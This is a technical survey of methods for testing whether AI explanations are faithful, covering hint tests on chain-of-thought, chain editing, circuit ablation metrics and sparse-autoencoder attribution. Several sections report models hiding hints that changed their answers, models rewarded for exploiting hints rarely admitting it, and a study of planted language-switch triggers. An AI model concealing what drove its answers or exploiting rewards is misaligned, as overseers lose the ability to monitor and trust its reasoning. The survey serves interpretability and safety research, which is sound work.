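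In Siegel and colleagues' example of the first test, the language model Llama 2 70B had to judge whether a text supports or contradicts a claim. The text described a carriage pulled by four horses, and the claim was that the horses were scrawny. The model explained that the horses might or might not be scrawny. When the tester changed "horses" to "joyous horses", the model explained that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. The second explanation passes the test because it mentions the inserted word.

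Siegel and colleagues point out two flaws in the test. A model can pass every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the explanation then always includes the inserted word. The test also ignores any change that doesn't flip the answer, so it counts a word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% but not one that moves it from 1% to 49%.

Their version, the correlational counterfactual test, measures how far each inserted word moves the probabilities of all the answers:

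shift = ½ Σ |P(answer before) − P(answer after)|

For example, if "neutral" falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and "contradiction" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the shift is 0.7. The score is the correlation between these shifts and whether the explanations mention the words. Suppose a tester tries four words on two explainers, one that mentions only the words that mattered and one that copies the whole input:

| Inserted word | Shift | Answer changes | Selective explainer | Copying explainer |
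|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyous | 0.7 | Yes | Mentions it | Mentions it |
| plump | 0.5 | Yes | Mentions it | Mentions it |
| brown | 0.1 | No | Leaves it out | Mentions it |
| nearby | 0.1 | No | Leaves it out | Mentions it |

Both explainers get a perfect result on the original test, because both mention "joyous" and "plump". On the new test, the selective explainer has a correlation of 0.96. The copying explainer's correlation is undefined, because its mentions never vary and the formula divides zero by zero. If it left out one of the four words at random, its correlation would average zero.

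The difference matters with real models. The table shows results for Llama 2 70B when it explained its answers after giving them:

| Task | Answer-changing words left out | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions with five options | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Whether one sentence supports another | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Which sentence defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

Explanations of everyday questions rank first on the original test but last on the correlational test. They repeat large parts of the question, so mentioning a word is weak evidence that the word mattered. Writing the explanation before the answer didn't reliably help, since the correlation fell to 0.304 on the sentence-pair task but rose to 0.238 on the common-sense task.

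Both tests check only whether a word appears, so they would fail an explanation that replaced "joyous" with "happy" and pass one in which the horses were scrawny because they were joyous. Siegel and colleagues also inserted only single adjectives and adverbs, so their results provide little evidence about longer or subtler influences.

#### Comparing attributions for the answer and the explanation

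Another kind of test uses attribution methods. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) calculates which parts of an image and question influence a model's answer and which influence its written explanation, then compares the two. CC-SHAP, by Parcalabescu and Frank, makes a similar comparison for text using Shapley values. A large difference suggests that the model based its explanation on different information than its answer.

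A close match is weaker evidence, because these methods don't check what the explanation says. If a model picks B because of the professor and then invents a justification for B, the professor influences both the answer and the explanation. The attributions could therefore match almost perfectly even though the explanation never mentions the professor.

### Planting hints in the prompt

Hint tests apply the idea of a planted feature to prompts. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure on 12 reasoning models (models trained to write long chains of thought) with publicly available weights:

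1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the one in the hint.
4. Count the share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Young took the design from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic. According to Young, the study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. It also found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

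Young's own rates were much higher. He used 498 questions, and the five kinds of written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the attempts. With another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, the chains acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered too:

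| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question include this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in this study, nearly twice the rate Anthropic had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since Anthropic's study. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that models have become more faithful.

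The procedure also assumes that the hint caused the change. On a hard question, a model may be close to guessing, and almost any added sentence could change its answer. If the new answer happens to match the hint, the test will require the chain to mention a hint that had no particular influence. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model first answers correctly, and by making them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. A tester could also add an irrelevant sentence to the same questions and measure how often the answer changes.

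Models may disclose hints that point to wrong answers more often than hints that lead them to right ones, though, so testing only with wrong-answer hints may overstate how often they disclose hints in general. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

#### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

Many users see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. In a rougher check based on keywords, Young found words that referred to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that a final answer to a multiple-choice question may contain little more than a letter, which leaves no room to mention the hint. In either case, someone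 who reads only the answer will usually see no sign of the hint's influence.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants the hint in the model's chain of thought. For example, the tester inserts a thought that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The tester then knows which thought to look for when the model explains its answer. The inserted thoughts affected the outputs, but the models tended not to disclose them.

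#### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The result of a hint test also depends on how the chains are judged. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compares three judging methods on the same 10,276 cases. A program that searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found acknowledgements of the hint in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models reviewed the chains in which the program had found nothing, the total rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether, according to the chain, the answer depended on the hint, and gave the lowest figure, 69.7%.

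The judges' verdicts differed most on the professor hint. The program and panel counted 97.3% of these chains as acknowledging the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. Only the program and panel found an acknowledgement in 883 chains, and only Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 2 chains. The two agreed on 56.5% of the chains, barely more than the 54% expected by chance at those rates. The ranking of models also depended on the judge, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one and seventh under the other.

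Young doesn't claim that any of the judges is correct, and advises researchers to report the range. The stricter question seems better for testing faithfulness, because the answer changed to match the hint in every sampled case. If a chain mentions the professor, includes a claim to ignore him and then reaches his answer by "independent" reasoning, it probably misdescribes what happened. But someone monitoring the model for outside influence may need only the mention, because it shows where to look.

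These tests aren't standardized. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but evaluate and report them differently, so readers can't compare the figures directly.

### Editing the chain of thought

Hint tests check whether a chain discloses a known influence. To find out whether the answer depends on the chain, a tester can edit the chain and ask for the answer again. Lanham and colleagues proposed four edits in 2023, which Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*:

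| Test | Edit | If the answer depends on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the chain short | The answer should change |
| Adding mistakes | Put an error in one step and let the model write the rest again | The answer should change |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model write the rest again | The answer should stay the same |
| Filler tokens | Replace the whole chain with dots | The answer should change |

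Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408. The tester changes 68 to 58 in this chain of reasoning. If the model now answers 398, it used the number in the chain. If it still answers 408, it may have ignored the chain, or it may have detected the error and corrected it. The test counts both cases as unfaithful, although the model must have used the chain to correct the error.

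The filler test shares two weaknesses with other removal tests. If the model can also work out the answer directly from the question, its answer will stay the same even if it originally used the chain. And if the answer changes, that may be partly because a row of dots is unusual input, not only because the chain is missing.

The original tests recorded only whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava also measure the fall in the probability of the original answer. If that probability drops from 0.90 to 0.55, the score is 0.35, even though the model's answer hasn't changed.

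*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) takes the results of such tests as a sign that chains may not be faithful, especially in larger models. It also cites work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. But it notes that chains tend to be more faithful when a model needs them to do the task. Most hint tests use cues that give the answer away, so the model doesn't need to reason about them. These tests may therefore underestimate how much a chain reveals about a long calculation that the model can't do without writing it down.

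A newer test, by Tutek and colleagues, changes the model instead of the text. The tester trains the model to forget the content of one step in its chain of thought, then checks whether the answer changes. The chain counts as faithful if forgetting at least one step changes the answer. This avoids giving the model strange inputs, but it can test only knowledge that the chain mentions. It also works poorly for arithmetic, because a model trained to forget a number in one step may then fail at unrelated sums.

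### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network spreads its calculation over too many internal values for a short text to report them all. A chain of thought may therefore leave out the hint and still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly.

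In a hint test on three small language models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed in every setting. Replacing the failed chains with dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Making Llama-3.2-3B forget a step in a failed chain changed its answer in at least half of the cases where that test was possible. A causal analysis also showed that a hint can affect the answer partly through a chain that never mentions it.

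These results show that the chains affected the answers, but a misleading chain can do so too. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to write invented chemistry in favour of B, which then makes it more likely to answer B. Replacing the chain with dots would change the answer, and part of the hint's influence would come through the chain. The chain would therefore pass both tests even though it does not reveal the reason for the answer.

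For their other argument, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 chains for each question. They kept the n chains that led to the hinted answer, counted the c that mentioned the hint, and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4b at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. The researchers take the rise as a sign that many omissions are due to incompleteness. With hints in the question's data or marked by black squares, the chance hardly rose with more attempts.

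The rise is weak evidence, because the formula increases with k whenever some chains mention the hint. If 10 of 100 chains mention it, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is about 84% for the same model. A user who reads a single chain still has a 90% chance of seeing no mention of the hint. The flat results for the other hints show mainly that almost no chains mention them.

Zaman and Srivastava's narrower claim is sound: omitting the hint doesn't prove that everything in the chain is false. They don't claim that all chains are faithful. How much the omission matters depends on the reader's purpose. A student who wants to follow the chemistry may not need to know about the professor. A safety monitor does need to know, as does anyone who asks what the model used to choose B. For them, leaving out the deciding cause is the most important kind of unfaithfulness, even if every sentence in the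 explanation is true.

### Testing the tests

Comparing the tests requires explanations that are known to be faithful or unfaithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava create such explanations by altering what a model treats as fact, an approach they call causal diagnosticity.

For example, one version of a model treats it as true that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the altered facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations to match, because the models' own explanations often omitted those facts.

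A test earns 1 point if it scores the faithful explanation higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it scores the unfaithful one higher. The average is its diagnosticity, and random scoring would give 0.5. The table shows the results for the two models, Qwen-2.5-7b first and Gemma-2-9b second:

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828, 0.893 | 0.561, 0.810 | 0.630, 0.843 | 0.682, 0.585 |
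| Early answering | 0.756, 0.838 | 0.534, 0.859 | 0.566, 0.724 | 0.468, 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534, 0.427 | 0.590, 0.639 | 0.614, 0.579 | 0.542, 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556, 0.525 | 0.535, 0.430 | 0.425, 0.385 | 0.448, 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.318, 0.939 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.442, 0.488 |

The filler-token test did best overall and was the only one to beat chance reliably on multi-hop reasoning, where the answer requires several facts. Measures based on probabilities generally did better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler-token test scored 0.828 with probabilities and 0.500 without them. If the answer rarely changes, a yes-or-no measure gives both explanations the same result. But using probabilities lowered the paraphrasing test's score on three of the four tasks.

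The filler test may have an advantage here that it would lack elsewhere. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 after the faithful explanation, 0.85 after the unfaithful one and 0.60 after dots. Subtracting the 0.60 gives scores of 0.35 and 0.25 but doesn't change their order, so the test in effect picks the explanation that makes the model more confident. When the prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher, lower confidence is unsurprising after an explanation that calls her a lawyer, because it contradicts the prompt, but a real unfaithful explanation may not contradict anything.

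Some of the answer keys are also doubtful. Zaman and Srivastava checked them by measuring whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but on analogies it did so for fewer than half of the pairs, perhaps because the edits conflicted with well-known facts about capital cities. The scores on analogies therefore deserve little weight. The benchmark also cannot be used to evaluate counterfactual tests, because those require the model to write a new explanation after each change.

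*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two faithfulness measures to select explanations as examples for a model's prompt. The two measures often selected different explanations, and the choice of measure affected how much the examples helped the model.

### Whether improving one measure improves the others

If all the measures captured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a framework called FaithMATE in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They generated several chains of thought for each question and scored them with one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and evaluated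 the trained model with the other measures. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The work is also a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

Training on one of the four editing tests improved the result on another only some of the time, in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Chance alone would give about 36 in each. Training on adding mistakes made the paraphrasing result worse in 8 of 12 cases. The mistakes test rewards a model for changing its answer when the chain changes, while the paraphrasing test rewards it for keeping its answer when only the wording changes. A model that becomes more sensitive to every edit will therefore do better on the first and worse on the second.

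Training on the forgetting test improved results on the text-based measures in 47 of 55 cases (85%), and training on the editing tests improved results on the forgetting test in 40 of 48 (83%). Sun and colleagues conclude that the forgetting test is the more reliable target. These similar rates hardly support that conclusion, but the gains from training on the editing tests also varied widely, which is better evidence. On logic questions, training on the filler-token test achieved about 79% of the gain from training directly on the forgetting test, while training on the early-answering test achieved only 23%.

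Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because the results depend heavily on how the judge identifies an acknowledgement. They claim only that their six measures partly agree, not that any of them is valid. Many of the shared gains came from chains that fitted their answers better. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip as a way to improve health but argued that spas might not improve it. After training, it made the same choice and argued from a fact in the question, that rest is good for health. The new explanation is more coherent, but we can't tell from the text alone whether the model now uses that fact to choose its answer.

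## Testing explanations of a network's internal workings

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the parts of a network that produce an answer, which heat maps and written explanations don't identify. They treat the network as a graph of components, with connections that carry one component's output to another. The components include attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which are blocks of neurons that process each word separately. A circuit is a small part of this graph that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

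GPT-2 Small can complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A circuit for this behaviour lists the components and connections that are supposed to pick out the right name. Researchers test the circuit by disabling parts of the network and checking whether it still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

### How much of the behaviour survives

Ablating a component means replacing its output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resampling uses its output on another prompt, such as one with different names. The tester ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how well the circuit performs.

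Let m be a measure of performance, such as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the common definition:

faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(everything ablated)]

Suppose m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit alone. The faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit preserves 80% of the performance.

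Like the sufficiency test for words, this test can miss one of two parts when either is enough. Testers therefore also ablate the circuit and keep everything else. If m is then 1.2, the same formula gives 0.2. This measure is called completeness, although a lower value is better. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer. For example, a circuit that gives 4.7 on its own has a faithfulness of 1.2. A circuit can also be wrong even if its faithfulness is exactly 1. If it omits one part that adds 0.7 and another that subtracts 0.7, it will still match the full model.

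*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests circuits of 20 neurons on 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Their average faithfulness was 1.01, and 14 of the 16 reached at least 0.95. But ablating the circuit cut the predicted word's probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. For some words, such as "mirror", a small circuit reproduced the prediction, yet much of the word's probability remained after the circuit's removal because the network had other ways to produce the same answer.

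Researchers also compare circuits with random ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Beating random choices is a weak test, as it is for attribution methods. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits, also compares its circuits with components that people had already identified, because the agent could earn a high faithfulness score with a circuit that is only an artefact of its reward.

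### Networks with known circuits

Proxy tasks can provide a stricter test here too, if the tester knows the network's mechanism. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights. The programmer writes in RASP, a language designed to match the parts of a transformer. Calculations on single tokens become MLPs, and operations that combine information from several tokens become attention heads.

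One of their programs calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has four layers, alternating between attention and MLPs. The first MLP marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and the second attention layer averages the marks. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing and exist only because the layers must alternate. A correct circuit includes only the two working layers, so a tester can check a proposed circuit against the program without ablating anything.

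Compiled networks are much more neatly organised than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own part of the network's internal representation, whereas trained networks are thought to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Tracr also omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most transformers. Lindner and colleagues make the networks somewhat more realistic by training a compression step that forces the variables to share dimensions.

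*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) shows how simple the uncompressed weights are. Thurnherr and Riesen trained a model to recover programs from these weights, and it reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly. They count a recovered program as valid if it behaves the same as the original, and more than 70% did. But, as with the two max programs, a program that behaves the same may not describe the steps that the weights carry out.

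InterpBench (2024) is a set of small transformers trained to follow a known circuit. Because their weights are set by training, they resemble ordinary networks more closely than compiled networks do. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls them semi-synthetic and warns that they lack the full complexity of what a language model learns from ordinary text.

Even when testers know the circuit, they have to decide how to represent it. InterpBench specifies which components to keep, but Geng and colleagues wanted to compare individual connections. For one network, the benchmark's graph translated directly into 30 connections. To reproduce what the components did, however, the researchers had to keep all 587 of the components' outgoing connections. A method that found only the original 30 could look perfect or badly incomplete, depending on which version the tester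 used.

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), provides shared tasks and scores for comparing methods that locate circuits or causal variables (intermediate quantities that a model calculates on the way to its answer). But the benchmark can't establish the true mechanism of an ordinary trained model, so the value of its results on such models depends on whether a better score means a better circuit.

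### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in pretrained language models for which researchers had already published circuits. The tasks were choosing a name, completing a year, completing Python documentation and forming an acronym. They compared only circuits of the same size, so neither had the advantage of including more of the network.

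They first scored each circuit on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the full model's probability for an answer and q is the circuit's. They then ran the circuit on 100 new prompts and counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model or, for the year task, a valid answer. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the lower divergence did worse on the new prompts.

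Some misranking is unavoidable because the two tests measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. Circuit A gives 0.95 and 0.05, and circuit B gives 0.49 and 0.51. Only A gives the same answer as the model, but its divergence from the model is 0.69, compared with 0.007 for B. B isn't obviously the worse explanation. Geng and colleagues recognise that the two tests can differ, so the size of the losses matters as well as their number.

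They first edited the reference circuits by replacing some of the connections or heads with others from outside the circuit. With resampling, the KL score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in the pretrained models. The median loss was one percentage point, so chance may explain many of these cases. But in 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs, the higher-ranked circuit did at least five points worse.

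Changing the ablation could make the results much worse. On the year task, the rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation. On one InterpBench network, zero ablation ranked an edited circuit above the known one in 71.7% of comparisons, and those edited circuits did 61 points worse on average. The test on new prompts always used resampling, so the worse results partly reflect a difference in how the two kinds of ablation rank circuits. On the InterpBench network, though, the known mechanism supports the ranking from resampling.

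Geng and colleagues then ran four automated search methods. EAP uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection, and EAP-IG does the same with integrated gradients. ACDC removes connections one at a time if the model can do without them, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows the share of pairs misranked on the pretrained models, with the average loss among those pairs in percentage points:

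| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The loss of 11.75 points is the largest, and most of the others are below 3. But even with resampling, a researcher who trusted the score would have chosen the worse circuit in about one in eight to one in four comparisons. Two other scores, based on differences in logits (a model's raw scores for each answer) and in probabilities, had similar error rates.

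Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion, in which ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the network. A circuit may then score well because it works with the replacement signals, not because it does what the full model does.

To test this, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that made the score rank the better circuit higher, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. This is good evidence that the replaced signals matter, but the search tried up to 50 sets for each pair. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restored signals can reverse any ranking. The restored signals may also give a circuit information that it couldn't calculate itself,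 so Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a better score.

Their results concern only behaviour, because the test on new prompts can't detect when a circuit reaches the right answers through a different mechanism. Published circuits are also imperfect standards for comparison. The one for Python documentation matched only 34% of the full model's answers, and three of the four search methods did slightly better on average.

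### Comparing circuits between networks

Researchers also use circuits to check whether two networks solve a problem the same way. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that the answer can depend even on how a program breaks ties. They trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs, such as proving "p and q" from separate proofs of p and q. One transformer was dense, and another had 75% of its weights fixed at zero.

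The comparison used the ten attention heads with the most connections in each network's circuit. Overlap was the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.666, about the same as if the two sets shared eight heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by position in a list, so it tended to pick heads with the same index numbers in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common, although the circuits and scores hadn't changed.

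Comparing groups of connections gave a similar result to breaking ties at random. The two networks' groups had an overlap of 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups chosen at random in proportion to their scores. This is little evidence that the networks shared a circuit, though someone who reported only the 0.163 would have concluded that they did.

Other conclusions were more stable. Sheng and Fu compared circuits under three training conditions, and their ranking by size stayed the same when the extraction was repeated or the attention heads were represented differently. However, two extractions can agree on a circuit's size without finding the same components.

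They also tested a more specific claim about proofs that combine several rules. In the sparse network, they ablated the components that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. The ablation therefore didn't simply damage the whole network, but the ablated components mattered much more for some proofs than others.

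Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report which kind of circuit they extracted, the extraction rule and its threshold, how they broke ties, and the random baseline for any comparison.

### Attribution to learned features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study the features found by a sparse autoencoder instead. This second network learns to rebuild the activity x at some point in the model as

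x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction in the model's internal space and each h is the strength of one feature, which is usually zero. A person can then try to label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. To test what a feature does, a researcher can ablate it by setting its h to zero, or steer the model by increasing h.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether SHAP could predict the results of steering. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small to classify film reviews as positive or not. They then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. Separately, they measured how much steering each feature changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as GPT-2's next word.

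Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP scores and the size of the effects was 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network, and even the higher figure explains only about 8% of the variation in the ranks. The direction of the scores had no reliable correlation with the direction of the effects (−0.054 and −0.157). On the neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods was not evidence that they had found the features GPT-2 uses.

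The SHAP calculation is exact on the linear probe, so these results don't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe. But the probe is a separate model from GPT-2 and may rely on a feature that GPT-2 ignores when it chooses its next word. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using an explanation of a probe to explain the language model.

The result for direction also has a simpler cause. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP score over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this average is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its average strength in those sentences and in a background sample. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly due to chance. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and an average strength of 0.48 in the test sentences scores −0.04 if its background average is 0.50, but 0.06 if its background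 average is 0.45. The sign changes even though a stronger feature always makes the probe more likely to predict "positive". The probe's weights don't have this problem, and their direction correlated with the effects at 0.410.

Scoring each sentence separately also avoids the problem, but it didn't help much. Among features active in a sentence, the correlation between the direction of the SHAP scores and the effects of ablation was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network. The measure of GPT-2's preference was noisy too. Deleting the only emotional word from a sentence moved the preference in the expected direction in only 77% of cases.

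### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

A planted trigger makes it easier to see what a feature does, because the tester knows which input causes the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models trained with harmless triggers. If an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. Another phrase makes it continue in German.

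Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active on prompts with the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They scored each feature as a trigger detector by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. They then ablated the features to see whether the model stopped switching languages, and steered them to see whether it switched without the trigger. The table shows the best results from several autoencoders at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

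| Location of features | Best F1, both languages | French without trigger, after steering | Fall in French after ablation | German without trigger, after steering | Fall in German after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

Features in all three places detected the triggers perfectly, but only those in the residual stream gave much control over the language. For German, even these could stop the switch but not cause it. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text.

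An autoencoder can also fail to preserve the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Replacing the model's activity with the version rebuilt by two of the four residual-stream autoencoders reduced how often the triggers produced French to 0%, and German to 33% or less, before any ablation. Some of these autoencoders' features still detected the triggers perfectly. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted an ablation only if the model still switched languages at least half the time with the rebuilt activity in place.

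They also used gradient times input to score each feature's contribution to the model's preference for French words over English ones. At layer 31, the last layer, three of the features they had selected as possible detectors were among the top 20 by attribution on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts. Yet steering any one of them produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating all three didn't suppress French, which went from 71% to 77%.

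Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect a choice of language made in earlier layers. The attributions may still accurately measure the effect of a small change on the scores for the next word. If French words lead by 12 and removing the features lowers that lead by 3, the model will still write in French. A developer who wants to disable the trigger should therefore use attribution only to choose candidate features, then ablate them to see whether the model stops switching languages.

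## Why there is no general proof of faithfulness

Proving that an explanation is faithful would require a formal definition of what it means for a model to use a feature. The explanation would need a fixed meaning, so that it is either true or false under that definition. The proof would also have to hold for every relevant input, not only the tested ones.

It is easy to prove that an explanation of a very small model is faithful. Suppose the model is f(x1, x2) = 2x1, and a model "uses" a feature if changing that feature alone can change the output. Then the explanation "this model uses x1 but not x2" is true for every input, which follows directly from the formula. Nobody can prove faithfulness for explanation methods in general, because researchers disagree about how to define it, explanations leave out most of what a network does, and a network has far too many possible inputs to check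 one by one.

### Features that help the model but reveal nothing about the label

Suppose a model has to predict a quantity y from two measurements, x1 = y + d and x2 = d, where d is a disturbance unrelated to y. The best predictor is x1 − x2, which always equals y. On its own, x2 gives no information about y, but the model needs it to remove the disturbance from x1. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable.

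Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) use almost the same example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, along with a more realistic one. A disease may be linked to blood pressure, whose normal level depends on age. A model may then use age to correct the blood pressure reading, although age alone doesn't predict the disease.

Whether the model "uses" x2 depends on what we change. If y = 1 and d = 3, then x1 = 4, x2 = 3 and the output is 1. If a tester changes only x2, to 5, the output falls to −1, so x2 seems to matter. But if the disturbance d rises from 3 to 5, the inputs become 6 and 5 and the output is still 1. Haufe and colleagues point out that the output is statistically independent of x2, and question what it means to say that a model uses such a feature.

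Haufe and colleagues propose a condition called the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives nonzero attributions only to features that are statistically associated with the quantity the model predicts. In this example, x2 should get 0, but the gradient gives it −1. They list integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation among the other methods that credit suppressors.

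These methods look faithful in removal tests because they credit x2, and replacing x2 with 0 changes the output from y to y + d, which makes the predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues see this as a flaw in the tests. But the model does subtract x2 every time, so the tests give the right result if faithfulness means reporting what the model used.

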